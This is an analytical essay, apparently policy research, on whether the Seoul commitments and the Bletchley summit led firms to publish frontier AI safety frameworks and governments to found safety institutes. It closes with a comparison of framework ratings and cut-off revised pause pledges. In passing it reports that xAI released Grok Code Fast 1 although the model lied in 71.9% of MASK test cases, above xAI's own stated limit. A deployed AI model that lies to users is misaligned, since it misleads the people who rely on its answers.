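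Two signatories published frameworks between the Seoul summit and the end of 2024, seven in the first three months of 2025, and none in the following nine months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March, and the December update counted the same twelve. If companies had published because frameworks were becoming normal in the industry, more should have followed in the spring and summer. The pattern therefore suggests that they were responding to a deadline more than to a trend. It may also mean that every company willing to publish had done so by March, which would fit the view that pledges mostly identify companies that were already willing.

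### Causing, hastening and shaping

Saying the Seoul commitments "worked" could mean that they caused companies to publish frameworks, changed when companies published them, or influenced what companies wrote in them. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and publication dates are mostly evidence about timing.

The cluster of publication dates is good evidence that the Seoul deadline moved some of them, but it doesn't show how far or in which direction. A company that had planned to publish in April might have hurried, while one that finished its framework in November might have held it back for the summit, in which case the pledge would have caused a delay. To show that Seoul moved a particular company's date, researchers need dated drafts or an internal schedule that shows when the company would otherwise have published.

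To show that the Seoul commitments caused a company to publish a framework, researchers need evidence that it was not already planning to publish one. The measured effect also depends on the comparison date. Suppose a company published in February 2025 because of Seoul, but would otherwise have published that September because of European rules. Seoul's effect is one additional framework if measured in March, but zero if measured in December, because the company would have had one by then anyway. Over the whole period, the effect is that the company published seven months earlier.

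The companies' own explanations give some evidence. Amazon called its framework "consistent with" its endorsement of the commitments, and Meta described its own as "in line with" them. Both companies claimed compliance without saying why they acted. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the clearest statement of cause from any signatory, saying that the framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Microsoft had some reason to flatter the governments that organized the pledge, but it could have done that with a phrase like Amazon's.

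METR describes documents from IBM and Samsung as responses to the Seoul commitments but does not include them in the twelve. If that description is right, Seoul changed what both companies did even though neither fully complied. Anthropic had already met the commitment to publish eight months before it signed. It would therefore rank well above IBM and Samsung on compliance, but below them on how much Seoul affected publication.

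Another possible cause is METR. It was promoting the idea before any government did, and Amazon thanked it for feedback on the framework. METR's help might have been enough without a pledge. But Amazon may have asked for that help only because of its pledge, in which case METR was part of how the pledge worked. Their correspondence would show who approached whom, and when.

The claim that the Seoul commitments shaped the content of companies' frameworks has the weakest support. The pledge calls for risk thresholds and for halting work on a model whose risks can't be kept within them. METR found in March 2025 that six of the nine frameworks published after the summit had capability thresholds, and only three, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft, included conditions for halting both development and deployment. If the pledge had largely determined what companies wrote, more of the frameworks should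 include these provisions.

A company whose framework matches the Seoul text may have copied an older framework instead. Thresholds and halting conditions were already in the frameworks that the pledge drew on, so Microsoft could have taken them from Anthropic without reading the pledge. Details that appear in the Seoul text but not in the older frameworks would be better evidence of its influence. Possible examples are the commitments to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including companies' home governments where appropriate, and to explain how outsiders help assess whether companies are following their frameworks. Researchers could use public documents to check whether these details are common in frameworks from after May 2024 and missing from the original versions of the three earlier ones. If so, the pledge probably shaped the later frameworks' content.

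### Companies that did not sign

Comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed would help separate the pledge's effect from that of everything else that happened in early 2025, but such companies are hard to find. All twelve frameworks on METR's list belong to signatories, but Magic published its framework before it signed, which weakens the list as evidence that the pledge had an effect.

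Some American candidates can be found among the companies that signed the White House commitments. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed those but not the Seoul ones. None of the six is on METR's list, compared with 12 of the 20 Seoul signers, a gap of 60 percentage points. But the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Most of these six companies were not trying to build such models, so they had little reason to publish a framework with or without a pledge.

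Chinese companies are a better match in what they build. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed but develop models close to the frontier, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tracks both alongside six signatories. But they work under a different government, sell to different customers, and have also made a similar promise.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for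 security. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The largest difference is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company must not let its models exceed, and on what happens if a model reaches one.

This complicates the comparison in two ways. DeepSeek can't stand in for a company without a pledge, because it has made one, and that pledge has implicit government support that the Seoul text lacks in China. And if Seoul inspired the Chinese commitments, any improvement they caused at DeepSeek is also an effect of Seoul. That improvement would narrow the gap between signers and non-signers, making Seoul look less effective than it was.

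Not signing was also partly a choice. According to Singer, the organizers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed there. The companies that did not sign may have had less interest in publishing a framework, or less freedom to join a foreign initiative.

Comparing companies within China at least holds the country constant. By November 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework, and no Chinese non-signer appears on METR's list. Signing therefore made no visible difference to publication in China, while 12 of the 17 signatories based elsewhere had published. Signing may have mattered only where governments, journalists or customers cared about this promise. But MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline with no framework ready, so they may never have intended to meet it. Three companies are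 too few to tell which explanation is right.

A researcher could still compare the Seoul signatories with the seventeen Chinese companies to test whether a pledge with a deadline and red lines produces more published frameworks than a pledge without them. Because both groups made pledges, the comparison wouldn't test whether a pledge works better than no pledge.

### The laws that came after

Publication could count as evidence for Seoul only for a short period. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, includes a safety chapter for the most capable models. The chapter is dated July 10, 2025, and companies that sign it agree to adopt a safety and security framework, much the same kind of document that companies promised at Seoul. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the EU's AI Act in some other way.

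California went further that September with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). As METR quotes it, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The duty took effect in January 2026. If a company publishes its first framework now, the date alone is not enough to tell whether it is keeping its Seoul promise, obeying California or preparing for European regulators.

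Neither Mistral AI nor IBM had published a qualifying framework by December 2025, but both have signed the EU Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If either publishes a framework, the Code is enough to explain it. xAI produced a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own May 10 deadline for the final version. By December its framework was no longer marked as a draft, but xAI had also signed the Code's safety chapter. The Seoul commitments plausibly explain the draft, but probably not the final version.

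The content of later frameworks shows the influence of the new rules more clearly. In February 2025 Microsoft tracked dangerous capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that the Code requires companies to manage, and Microsoft added the two it had not already listed separately. A match this specific would also be good evidence of Seoul's influence. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI signed the same Code and as of December 2025 did not list manipulation among the risks it tracked.

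Defenders of the Seoul commitments can object that the laws may be a result of the pledge rather than a rival cause. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said at the time that the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", as *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) reports. Singer says that in China, an industry pledge and related recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If something similar happened after Seoul, leaving out every framework that companies published because of SB 53 would understate what the pledge achieved.

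The argument is plausible, because lawmakers find it easier to require something that large companies already do. But the idea of requiring it is older than the pledge. California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Seoul. That bill, which the governor vetoed in September, would have made developers of the largest models write and follow a safety protocol. In March 2024, the European Parliament approved the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Lawmakers therefore can't have got the idea from Seoul, though the pledge could have made the laws easier to pass or affected what they require.

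Researchers could test both possibilities by tracing each requirement back to the Seoul text, to SB 1047 or to an individual company's framework. A requirement that appears first in the Seoul text would support the defenders' argument, but one that was already in Anthropic's 2023 policy would not, since the drafters could have taken it from there. Two 2025 documents make similar comparisons. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing, and METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies, marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53.

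Hearing records and the drafters' papers would show more about whether Seoul helped the laws pass. Supporters of SB 53 might have told hesitant legislators that companies had already promised to publish frameworks, or pointed to the companies that failed to do so. Either argument would give Seoul some part in the law, and the second would mean that broken promises helped produce it. If legislators mentioned only Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, there would be little reason to credit the pledge, because both companies published theirs before it existed.

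## AI safety institutes after Bletchley and the tracing of government decisions

Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to produce a document by a certain date. The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing that specific for governments, yet within about a year several of the countries that signed it had AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The declaration mentions developing public-sector capability but does not call for institutes, so counting them doesn't measure compliance. The institutes may still be an effect of Bletchley. Few comparable countries stayed out of the declaration, so researchers can't rely on comparing signatories with non-signatories and have to use process tracing to examine how each government reached its decision.

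Researchers tracing these decisions also have to specify whether "Bletchley" means the declaration or the summit. Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's institute on October 26, 2023, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Governments signed the declaration on November 1, so their signatures can't have caused the British institute. Preparing to host the summit could have, because Sunak had announced the summit in June. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the summit, including the preparations for it, led governments to create institutes.

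### Six governments and their dates

No government has published its first internal plan for an institute, so the table starts with the earliest public sign of one.

| Government | Earliest public sign | Institute announced | Opened | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taskforce, April 2023 | October 26, 2023 | November 2, 2023 | About £100 million |
| United States | Executive order, October 30, 2023 | November 1, 2023 | First director named February 2024 | $10 million for 2024/25 |
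| Japan | Ruling-party paper, December 14, 2023 | December 21, 2023 | February 14, 2024 | Unclear |
| Canada | Budget package, April 2024 | April 2024 | November 2024 | C$50 million |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, June 2022 | May 2024 | Existing center took on the role | $37 million in 2022 |
| South Korea | Seoul summit, May 2024 | May 2024 | November 2024 | Unclear |

Most of the funding figures come from Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. They describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave, "heavily influenced" by the British process that culminated at Bletchley. They don't try to explain why the institutes emerged. The date for Singapore's center comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Yoo, Noh and colleagues, at a South Korean software policy institute, report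 that their government made its plan official at the Seoul summit.

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it that June as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes outlived the governments that founded them. In the IMF dispute, a commitment's survival through a change of government was evidence that it constrained states. Survival is weaker evidence here, because an organization with staff and a budget tends to outlast whatever led to its creation.

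### Four kinds of evidence

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) describes process tracing as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more likely under one explanation than under another. Building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, Collier sorts this evidence into four tests, according to how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

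A "straw in the wind" is a piece of evidence that makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. One example is that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the American institute in a speech at Bletchley. This fits the explanation that the summit prompted the decision, but her department could also have had a plan ready and chosen to announce it when the world's press was watching.

A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible, though meeting it doesn't prove the explanation. If the Bletchley summit caused a government to create an institute, the government must have decided to do so after learning of the summit. The explanation passes this test for Japan, because Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the country's institute seven weeks after the summit. It fails for Singapore's center, which opened more than a year before the summit was announced,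 although Bletchley could still explain why Singapore later gave the center a new role.

In the British case, the same fact can be a hoop test or a straw in the wind, depending on what the researcher assumes. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, two months before it announced the summit. If the taskforce was already the institute under another name, Bletchley fails the hoop test as a cause of the institute. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that the taskforce's original purpose was to build up British AI capabilities and encourage adoption, and that the government shifted its focus towards safety in June. The April date is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that Bletchley explains why Britain has a permanent body that tests models for dangers.

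Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation if researchers find it, but its absence weakens the explanation only slightly. An example would be an email from November 2023 in which a Japanese official proposed an institute because of what the delegation had heard at Bletchley. If researchers found no such email, the official might still have made the proposal in a meeting.

The nearest public document is the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), a set of urgent proposals on AI safety. Japan's ruling party published it a week before Kishida's announcement. The party argued that the world was already looking beyond rule-making, citing the British summit, the American and British institutes, guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries, and President Biden's executive order. This is good evidence that events abroad influenced the party. It doesn't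 prove that Bletchley did, because the summit is one item in a list and the party might have reached the same view without it.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. For example, British cabinet minutes might show that ministers had decided to close the taskforce, then reversed the decision because they wanted something to announce at the summit. That would confirm that the summit made the taskforce permanent and rule out that it would have become permanent anyway. Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker ones.

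### A worked example for Japan

Bennett, who helped develop the four tests, later decided it was misleading to call passing a hoop test "necessary" or passing a smoking-gun test "sufficient". In *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014), he argues that no evidence can make an explanation certain or impossible, and that the four tests differ only in degree. Bayes' theorem expresses those degrees in numbers.

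Let B be the claim that Japan would not have had an institute by the end of 2024 if there had been no Bletchley summit. Let E be the fact that the ruling party cited the summit when it called for action. Then:

P(B | E) = P(B) × P(E | B) / [P(B) × P(E | B) + P(not B) × P(E | not B)]

P(B) is the probability a researcher gives the claim before seeing the evidence. P(E | B) is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not B) is the chance of finding it if the claim is false.

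All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a researcher starts at 40%. If Bletchley was necessary, there might be a 60% chance that the party would cite it. If it wasn't necessary, there might still be a 40% chance, because the summit was recent and famous. The result is:

P(B | E) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 50%

The evidence is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the probability by only 10 points. Now suppose the researcher also finds an internal memo in which an official first proposes the institute on returning from Bletchley. Such a memo might have a 20% chance of existing and surviving if the summit was necessary, and a 2% chance if it wasn't. That makes it ten times as likely if the claim is true. The table shows what would happen to researchers who began with different views:

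| Starting probability | After the party's paper | After the memo as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 79% |
| 40% | 50% | 91% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% |

The party's paper leaves the three researchers' probabilities about as far apart as they were, while the memo would bring them much closer together. If the researcher who starts at 50% looked for the memo and didn't find it, that probability would fall only to 45%.

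The formula also works in reverse. Bennett points out that anyone who goes from 40% to 95% must believe the evidence was just over 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it is false. Someone who started out doubtful and is now confident that Bletchley led Japan to create its institute should be able to say which evidence was that strong, but it is hard to see which public document would qualify.

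Researchers can become too confident if they count similar documents separately. Several Japanese government presentations from 2024 and 2025 mention the summit or the foreign institutes. Treating three of them as independent, each with the same weight as the party's paper, would raise the probability from 40% to 69%. But officials in the same few offices probably copied from one another, so the second and third presentations add little evidence.

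The numbers are guesses, and researchers disagree about whether this exercise is worth the effort. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give step-by-step guidelines for it and discuss its technical pitfalls. For the institutes, its main advantage is showing where people disagree. Two researchers who both read the party's paper can find out whether they differ about Japan's plans before the summit or about how much a mention of the summit proves. Ideally, they should write down their estimates before reading the documents.

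### The taskforce, the order and imitation

In Britain, the summit probably affected the form of the institute more than its existence. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the launch as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". The institute's headline funding was about the same as the £100 million announced for the taskforce in April, which suggests the summit brought in little new money.

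The summit and the institute also had a common origin. In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he invited them to the summit and got them to agree to let the taskforce test their models before release. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped design the taskforce that spring and later led the summit negotiations, according to a TIME profile of him. So the same people, with the same worries, were working on both projects. Britain might well have built a testing body even if the summit had not taken place.

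American officials credited Biden's executive order with the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. Raimondo said in her Bletchley speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), that the institute would "fulfill priorities of the Executive Order", which the president had signed that week. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), says that the announcement "coincides with" the summit. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also connected its "origin story" with the order in an interview the next year, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

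The order is a strong rival explanation, but it doesn't fully explain the new institute. The department described the institute as supporting duties that the order had given it, but those duties didn't necessarily require a new institute. NIST already had people working on AI. Its timeline (NIST, 2024) lists a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and a working group on generative AI that June. The agency might have carried out the order through existing groups. Raimondo also announced her institute six days after Sunak announced his, and gave it the same name. The Americans probably borrowed at least the name, and perhaps the idea of a separate body.

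The American institute may also have resulted from both the order and the summit. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations need not exclude each other. The White House might have wanted an institute because of the order and announced it that week because of the summit. The order itself may have been timed for the summit, which opened two days later. Raimondo told her audience that the order built on the 2023 White House commitments, so those commitments may also have contributed to the institute's creation.

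Governments also copied one another. Japan's Cabinet Office said in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024) that Japan had founded its institute, "like the US and UK", because of growing international interest in AI safety. The Clifford profile describes the British model as one that the United States, Singapore and Japan had "emulated". Japan would have heard about the British and American institutes without a summit and could have copied them anyway. But if the summit led the United States to create its institute, and Japan acted because two allies had institutes, Bletchley would be an indirect cause of the Japanese one.

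Like the companies that published frameworks around the Paris summit, governments may only have used the summits as a "hook" for announcing plans they already had, to borrow a word from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Collier suggests looking for auxiliary outcomes, which are side effects that an explanation predicts outside the main chain of events. If governments time announcements to summits, other announcements should cluster around them too, and they did. The G7's code of conduct and Biden's order both came out in the week of Bletchley. In the week of the Seoul summit, South Korea confirmed its plan and the American institute published its strategy.

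This explanation fits Japan poorly. Kishida announced the institute seven weeks after Bletchley and five months before Seoul, when no summit was taking place. According to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, he told an expert panel that awareness of AI safety was growing internationally and that Japan needed an organization to research safety evaluation and set standards. Japan's is therefore the most likely of the first three institutes to be an effect of Bletchley, though imitation could explain it almost as well.

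### Signatories without an institute

Most of the countries that signed the Bletchley declaration had no AI safety institute a year later. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that experts from nine countries and the European Union were due to meet in November 2024 as a new network of institutes. All nine countries had signed the declaration, but 19 other signatories were not in the network. Even nine overstates the number of countries with institutes, since a month earlier Araujo and colleagues had found institutes or similar bodies in only six countries and the EU. Their list did not include three of the network's members, Australia, Kenya and South Korea.

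These cases show that signing was not enough to produce an institute, though Bletchley may still have affected the countries that did create one. The cases also limit how large the average effect could have been. If Bletchley didn't stop any country from creating an institute, it had no effect on this outcome in the 19 countries without one, so the average effect across all 28 by November 2024 was at most 9/28, or 32 percentage points. If Japan's was the only institute that would not have existed without the summit, the average effect was 1/28, or about 4 points.

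A researcher who traced only Japan's decisions would learn nothing about the other eight countries in the network. Starting with the countries that have the best records or the most talkative officials could exaggerate the summit's effect, because those may be the countries where it mattered most. Researchers could avoid this bias by choosing countries at random or tracing all nine.

Tracing decisions in signatory countries without an institute can also show what blocked one. Germany and Italy agreed in Seoul to help form the network, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, but neither was among the nine countries in November. They may have thought that the EU's AI Office, which has its own safety unit, made a national institute unnecessary. China had a network of safety organizations, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement.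 In India the question was still open eight months after Bletchley, when *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) examined whether the country needed an institute. Evidence that Indian officials were discussing one before November 2023 would count against Bletchley's importance. If the idea reached them through the summits, Bletchley affected the debate even though it hadn't yet led to an institute.

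### What officials remember and what records could show

No published academic study appears to use interviews with officials to explain why governments created these institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* gives the most detailed history of the British institute, but draws on published documents and press reports. TIME's article comes closer, because its reporter spoke to people who knew about the Downing Street meeting. But it focuses on how the institute worked with companies and doesn't test whether the summit led to the institute's creation.

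The accounts of that meeting show why memories need checking. TIME's sources said Sunak asked the executives why they had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the article places the meeting about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave in mid-June, which would be before the statement came out on May 30, 2023. He might have seen the statement before it was public, or the sources might have merged two events. The accounts also differ on whose idea the summit was. In TIME's version, Sunak invited the executives to a summit Britain was already planning, while in *From Turing to Tomorrow* the executives argued that Britain could lead one.

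Officials also have reasons to give or withhold credit. Sunak launched both the institute and the summit, so he has an interest in their success. In May 2026 he told The Star, for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework". He had used almost the same phrase shortly before Bletchley, so at least that part of his reasoning isn't hindsight. Kelly helped write the executive order she credited. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) describes signs of competition between Britain and the United States over who would lead on AI rules. If the Americans created an institute so that Britain wouldn't upstage them, the summit mattered a great deal, but they would have been reluctant to admit it.

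Official histories can change as well. AISI Japan's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), a presentation from the institute's first months, includes the British summit in a timeline of its background. Its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025), slides from May 2025, traces the institute's founding to both the summit and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started. By August, the institute had dropped the summit from the timeline but kept it in the heading. The July 2026 version credits only the Hiroshima process in the heading, though a footnote still links to the summit's website. The institute may have wanted room for newer events, or it may have preferred an origin in Japanese diplomacy. A researcher who had only the latest slides would underestimate how prominently officials mentioned Bletchley closer to the time.

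Interviews would be more useful if researchers asked officials for dates and documents as well as reasons. Researchers should also speak to people who opposed an institute or lost responsibilities to it, since they have less reason to defend the official account. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. A British official who said that the taskforce would have become permanent without a summit would be more believable than one who praised the summit. An American official who praised the summit would be more believable than one who said that the US institute would have been created without it.

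Records from the time would be better still. For Britain, the most useful would be cabinet papers and Treasury correspondence from April to October 2023 about the taskforce's future. If officials requested funding for a permanent body before the government began planning the summit, that would be strong evidence that Bletchley did not prompt the institute. For the United States, emails between the Commerce Department, NIST and the White House could show whether anyone had proposed an institute before the British invitation arrived. For Japan, the important period is the seven weeks between the summit and Kishida's announcement. Budget requests from the summer before the summit would show whether a ministry already wanted money for an institute.

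Much of this material is closed. British cabinet papers normally stay closed for about 20 years, and freedom-of-information laws in both Britain and the United States let officials withhold some records of internal policy discussions. The records governments do publish often start too late. Japan's Cabinet Office released minutes of the first meeting at which ministries coordinated their work with the country's AI safety institute (*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨*, 2024). The meeting took place two weeks after the institute had opened and lasted 35 minutes.

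Information requests can still be useful. The journalist Todd Feathers asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the American institute's consortium of outside partners, and the request site MuckRock lists the request, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, as completed. It covered the consortium's work, not the institute's founding. A similar request for messages from June to October 2023 that mention both a safety institute and the British summit would be narrow enough for an agency to search, and even heavily redacted replies might show when the idea of an institute first came up.

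## Safety frameworks after 2024, their ratings and the weakened pledges to pause

Companies publish each new version of their safety frameworks, and outside groups rate them, whereas governments can keep the records of their decisions closed for decades. The ratings are hard to use as evidence. Some raters put Meta above Google DeepMind, and others put it below. Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and its overall grade from the Future of Life Institute stayed the same.

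### Three raters and three standards

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, rate only the text of frameworks. In the 2026 revision of their study, they score twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each framework gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency.

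Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores rate what companies wrote, not whether they complied, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still score 10%. The standard is deliberately higher than current practice. A company that copied the best passage any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%.

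The Future of Life Institute rates companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including safety test results, lawsuits, whistleblower protections and military contracts. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain, and the institute averaged the results. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators and had only a short description of what an A or a C should mean. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

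In February 2025, The Midas Project graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories on how well they had kept each part of what they signed. It now maintains a public log, Watchtower, of changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

| Rater | What it rates | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of 12 frameworks | Four of its researchers | Risk management in other dangerous industries |
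| Future of Life Institute | Conduct and documents of 9 companies | Seven outside experts | The experts' own judgment |
| The Midas Project | Follow-through and policy changes | Its own staff | Each company's own promises |

xAI shows how much the standard matters. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%, the joint highest mark, for its policy on halting work when safeguards fall short, though they called the wording heavily hedged. In the same framework, published in August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports for The Midas Project. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SaferAI's mark and the Midas entry can both be right, because one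 is about what xAI wrote and the other is about what it did.

Different raters can also rank the companies in a different order. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework had firmer commitments on modeling threats and monitoring released models. The tracker AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher, and, like AI Lab Watch, it counts safety research and other work outside the frameworks. When the institute and SaferAI agree about a framework, their ratings are only partly independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to rate frameworks.

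It is hard to tell from the published ratings who paid for them, but some of the raters' interests are visible. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ratings with 24%. Much of G42's score comes from governance, one of four equally weighted groups of criteria. Without that group, G42 would fall to fifth and OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. G42 could have scored well without SaferAI favoring it, because a framework written with a rater's help is likely to include what the rater looks for.

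The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of its experts share those concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

### When a grade changes

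OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition of the institute's index, from winter 2025. The Summer 2026 table lists it as a C with 2.28 points, though the score is still given as a C+ in the text. A C+ is worth 2.3 on the US scale that the index uses, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points.

The overall score is the average of six domains, so 0.12 more points in any one domain would have closed the gap. Even if all seven experts graded that domain, one of them could have closed the gap by giving OpenAI 0.84 points more, which is less than a letter grade. One of the seven was new to the panel. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore very weak evidence that its conduct got worse.

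xAI fell from a D to an F, and at least three things changed at once. The institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, both in the domain on current harms. Experts failed xAI there, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including images of minors. This is serious conduct, but the earlier edition had no separate indicator for such incidents. xAI also left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less information about its internal practices.

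Experts grade whole domains and use their own weights, so the grades can't be recalculated using only the 35 indicators that appear in both editions. The institute could instead give each new panel some of the previous edition's evidence, with the dates removed. If the new panel graded that evidence more harshly than the old panel had, part of any fall in grades would come from the change of panel.

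Grades for Chinese companies will also rise, without any change at the companies, if a panel gives more weight to Chinese regulation. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and DeepSeek failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), got Ds that winter, and then fell to a D− and an F respectively. The 2025 report acknowledged that it scored self-governance practices that are less common among Chinese companies, which already face regulation. In 2026 the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules and said that Z.ai's rating largely reflected its regulatory environment.

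SaferAI's ratings also changed in scope. The first edition, in 2024, covered all public documents, including research papers and model reports, while the current one covers only frameworks. A company could therefore lose credit for a safety practice it described in a paper, even if it still follows that practice. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed from now on, which should make later comparisons more reliable.

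An unchanged grade can be just as misleading. Between the institute's two latest editions, Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, yet its grade stayed at C+. SaferAI's 34% is for the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge. That version got half marks on the criterion about pausing, so if all 65 criteria counted equally, losing those marks would lower the total by only 0.8 percentage points. Researchers who want to know what happened to a particular promise have to track it directly, because dropping it will barely change a broad score.

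### Whether ratings change what companies publish

Press exposure explains the best-documented disclosure in the institute's reports, though companies might also publish more because they expect to be graded. By summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after journalists revealed that the policy contained very restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

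A year later Anthropic had published one too. The institute's criticism may have contributed, but so may California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and includes protections for AI whistleblowers. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies now answered it. He is not a neutral source, and answering a survey is a small change in conduct.

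Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were rating them, and both revisions removed details that raise scores under the rating criteria. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils that oversee its framework with "appropriate governance function". Companies trying to raise their scores would not have made these cuts, though the ratings could have discouraged larger ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five companies with fuller frameworks in 2026 published them as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

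SaferAI writes a suggested improvement for each of its 780 pairs of company and criterion. It could run a better test by publishing a random half of these suggestions and withholding the rest until the companies had next revised their frameworks. If companies adopted more of the published suggestions than of the withheld ones, publication would be the likely reason, because a new law should affect both halves about equally. Companies could guess some of the withheld suggestions from the criteria, so the test would probably understate the effect of publication.

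### Four revised pledges

A company can improve a document easily, but pausing development could reduce its revenue and weaken its position in the market. A pledge to pause is therefore a harder test of whether promises affect what companies do. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have weakened or voided such pledges.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Revised pledge |
|---|---|---|
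| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: delay only in certain competitive situations |
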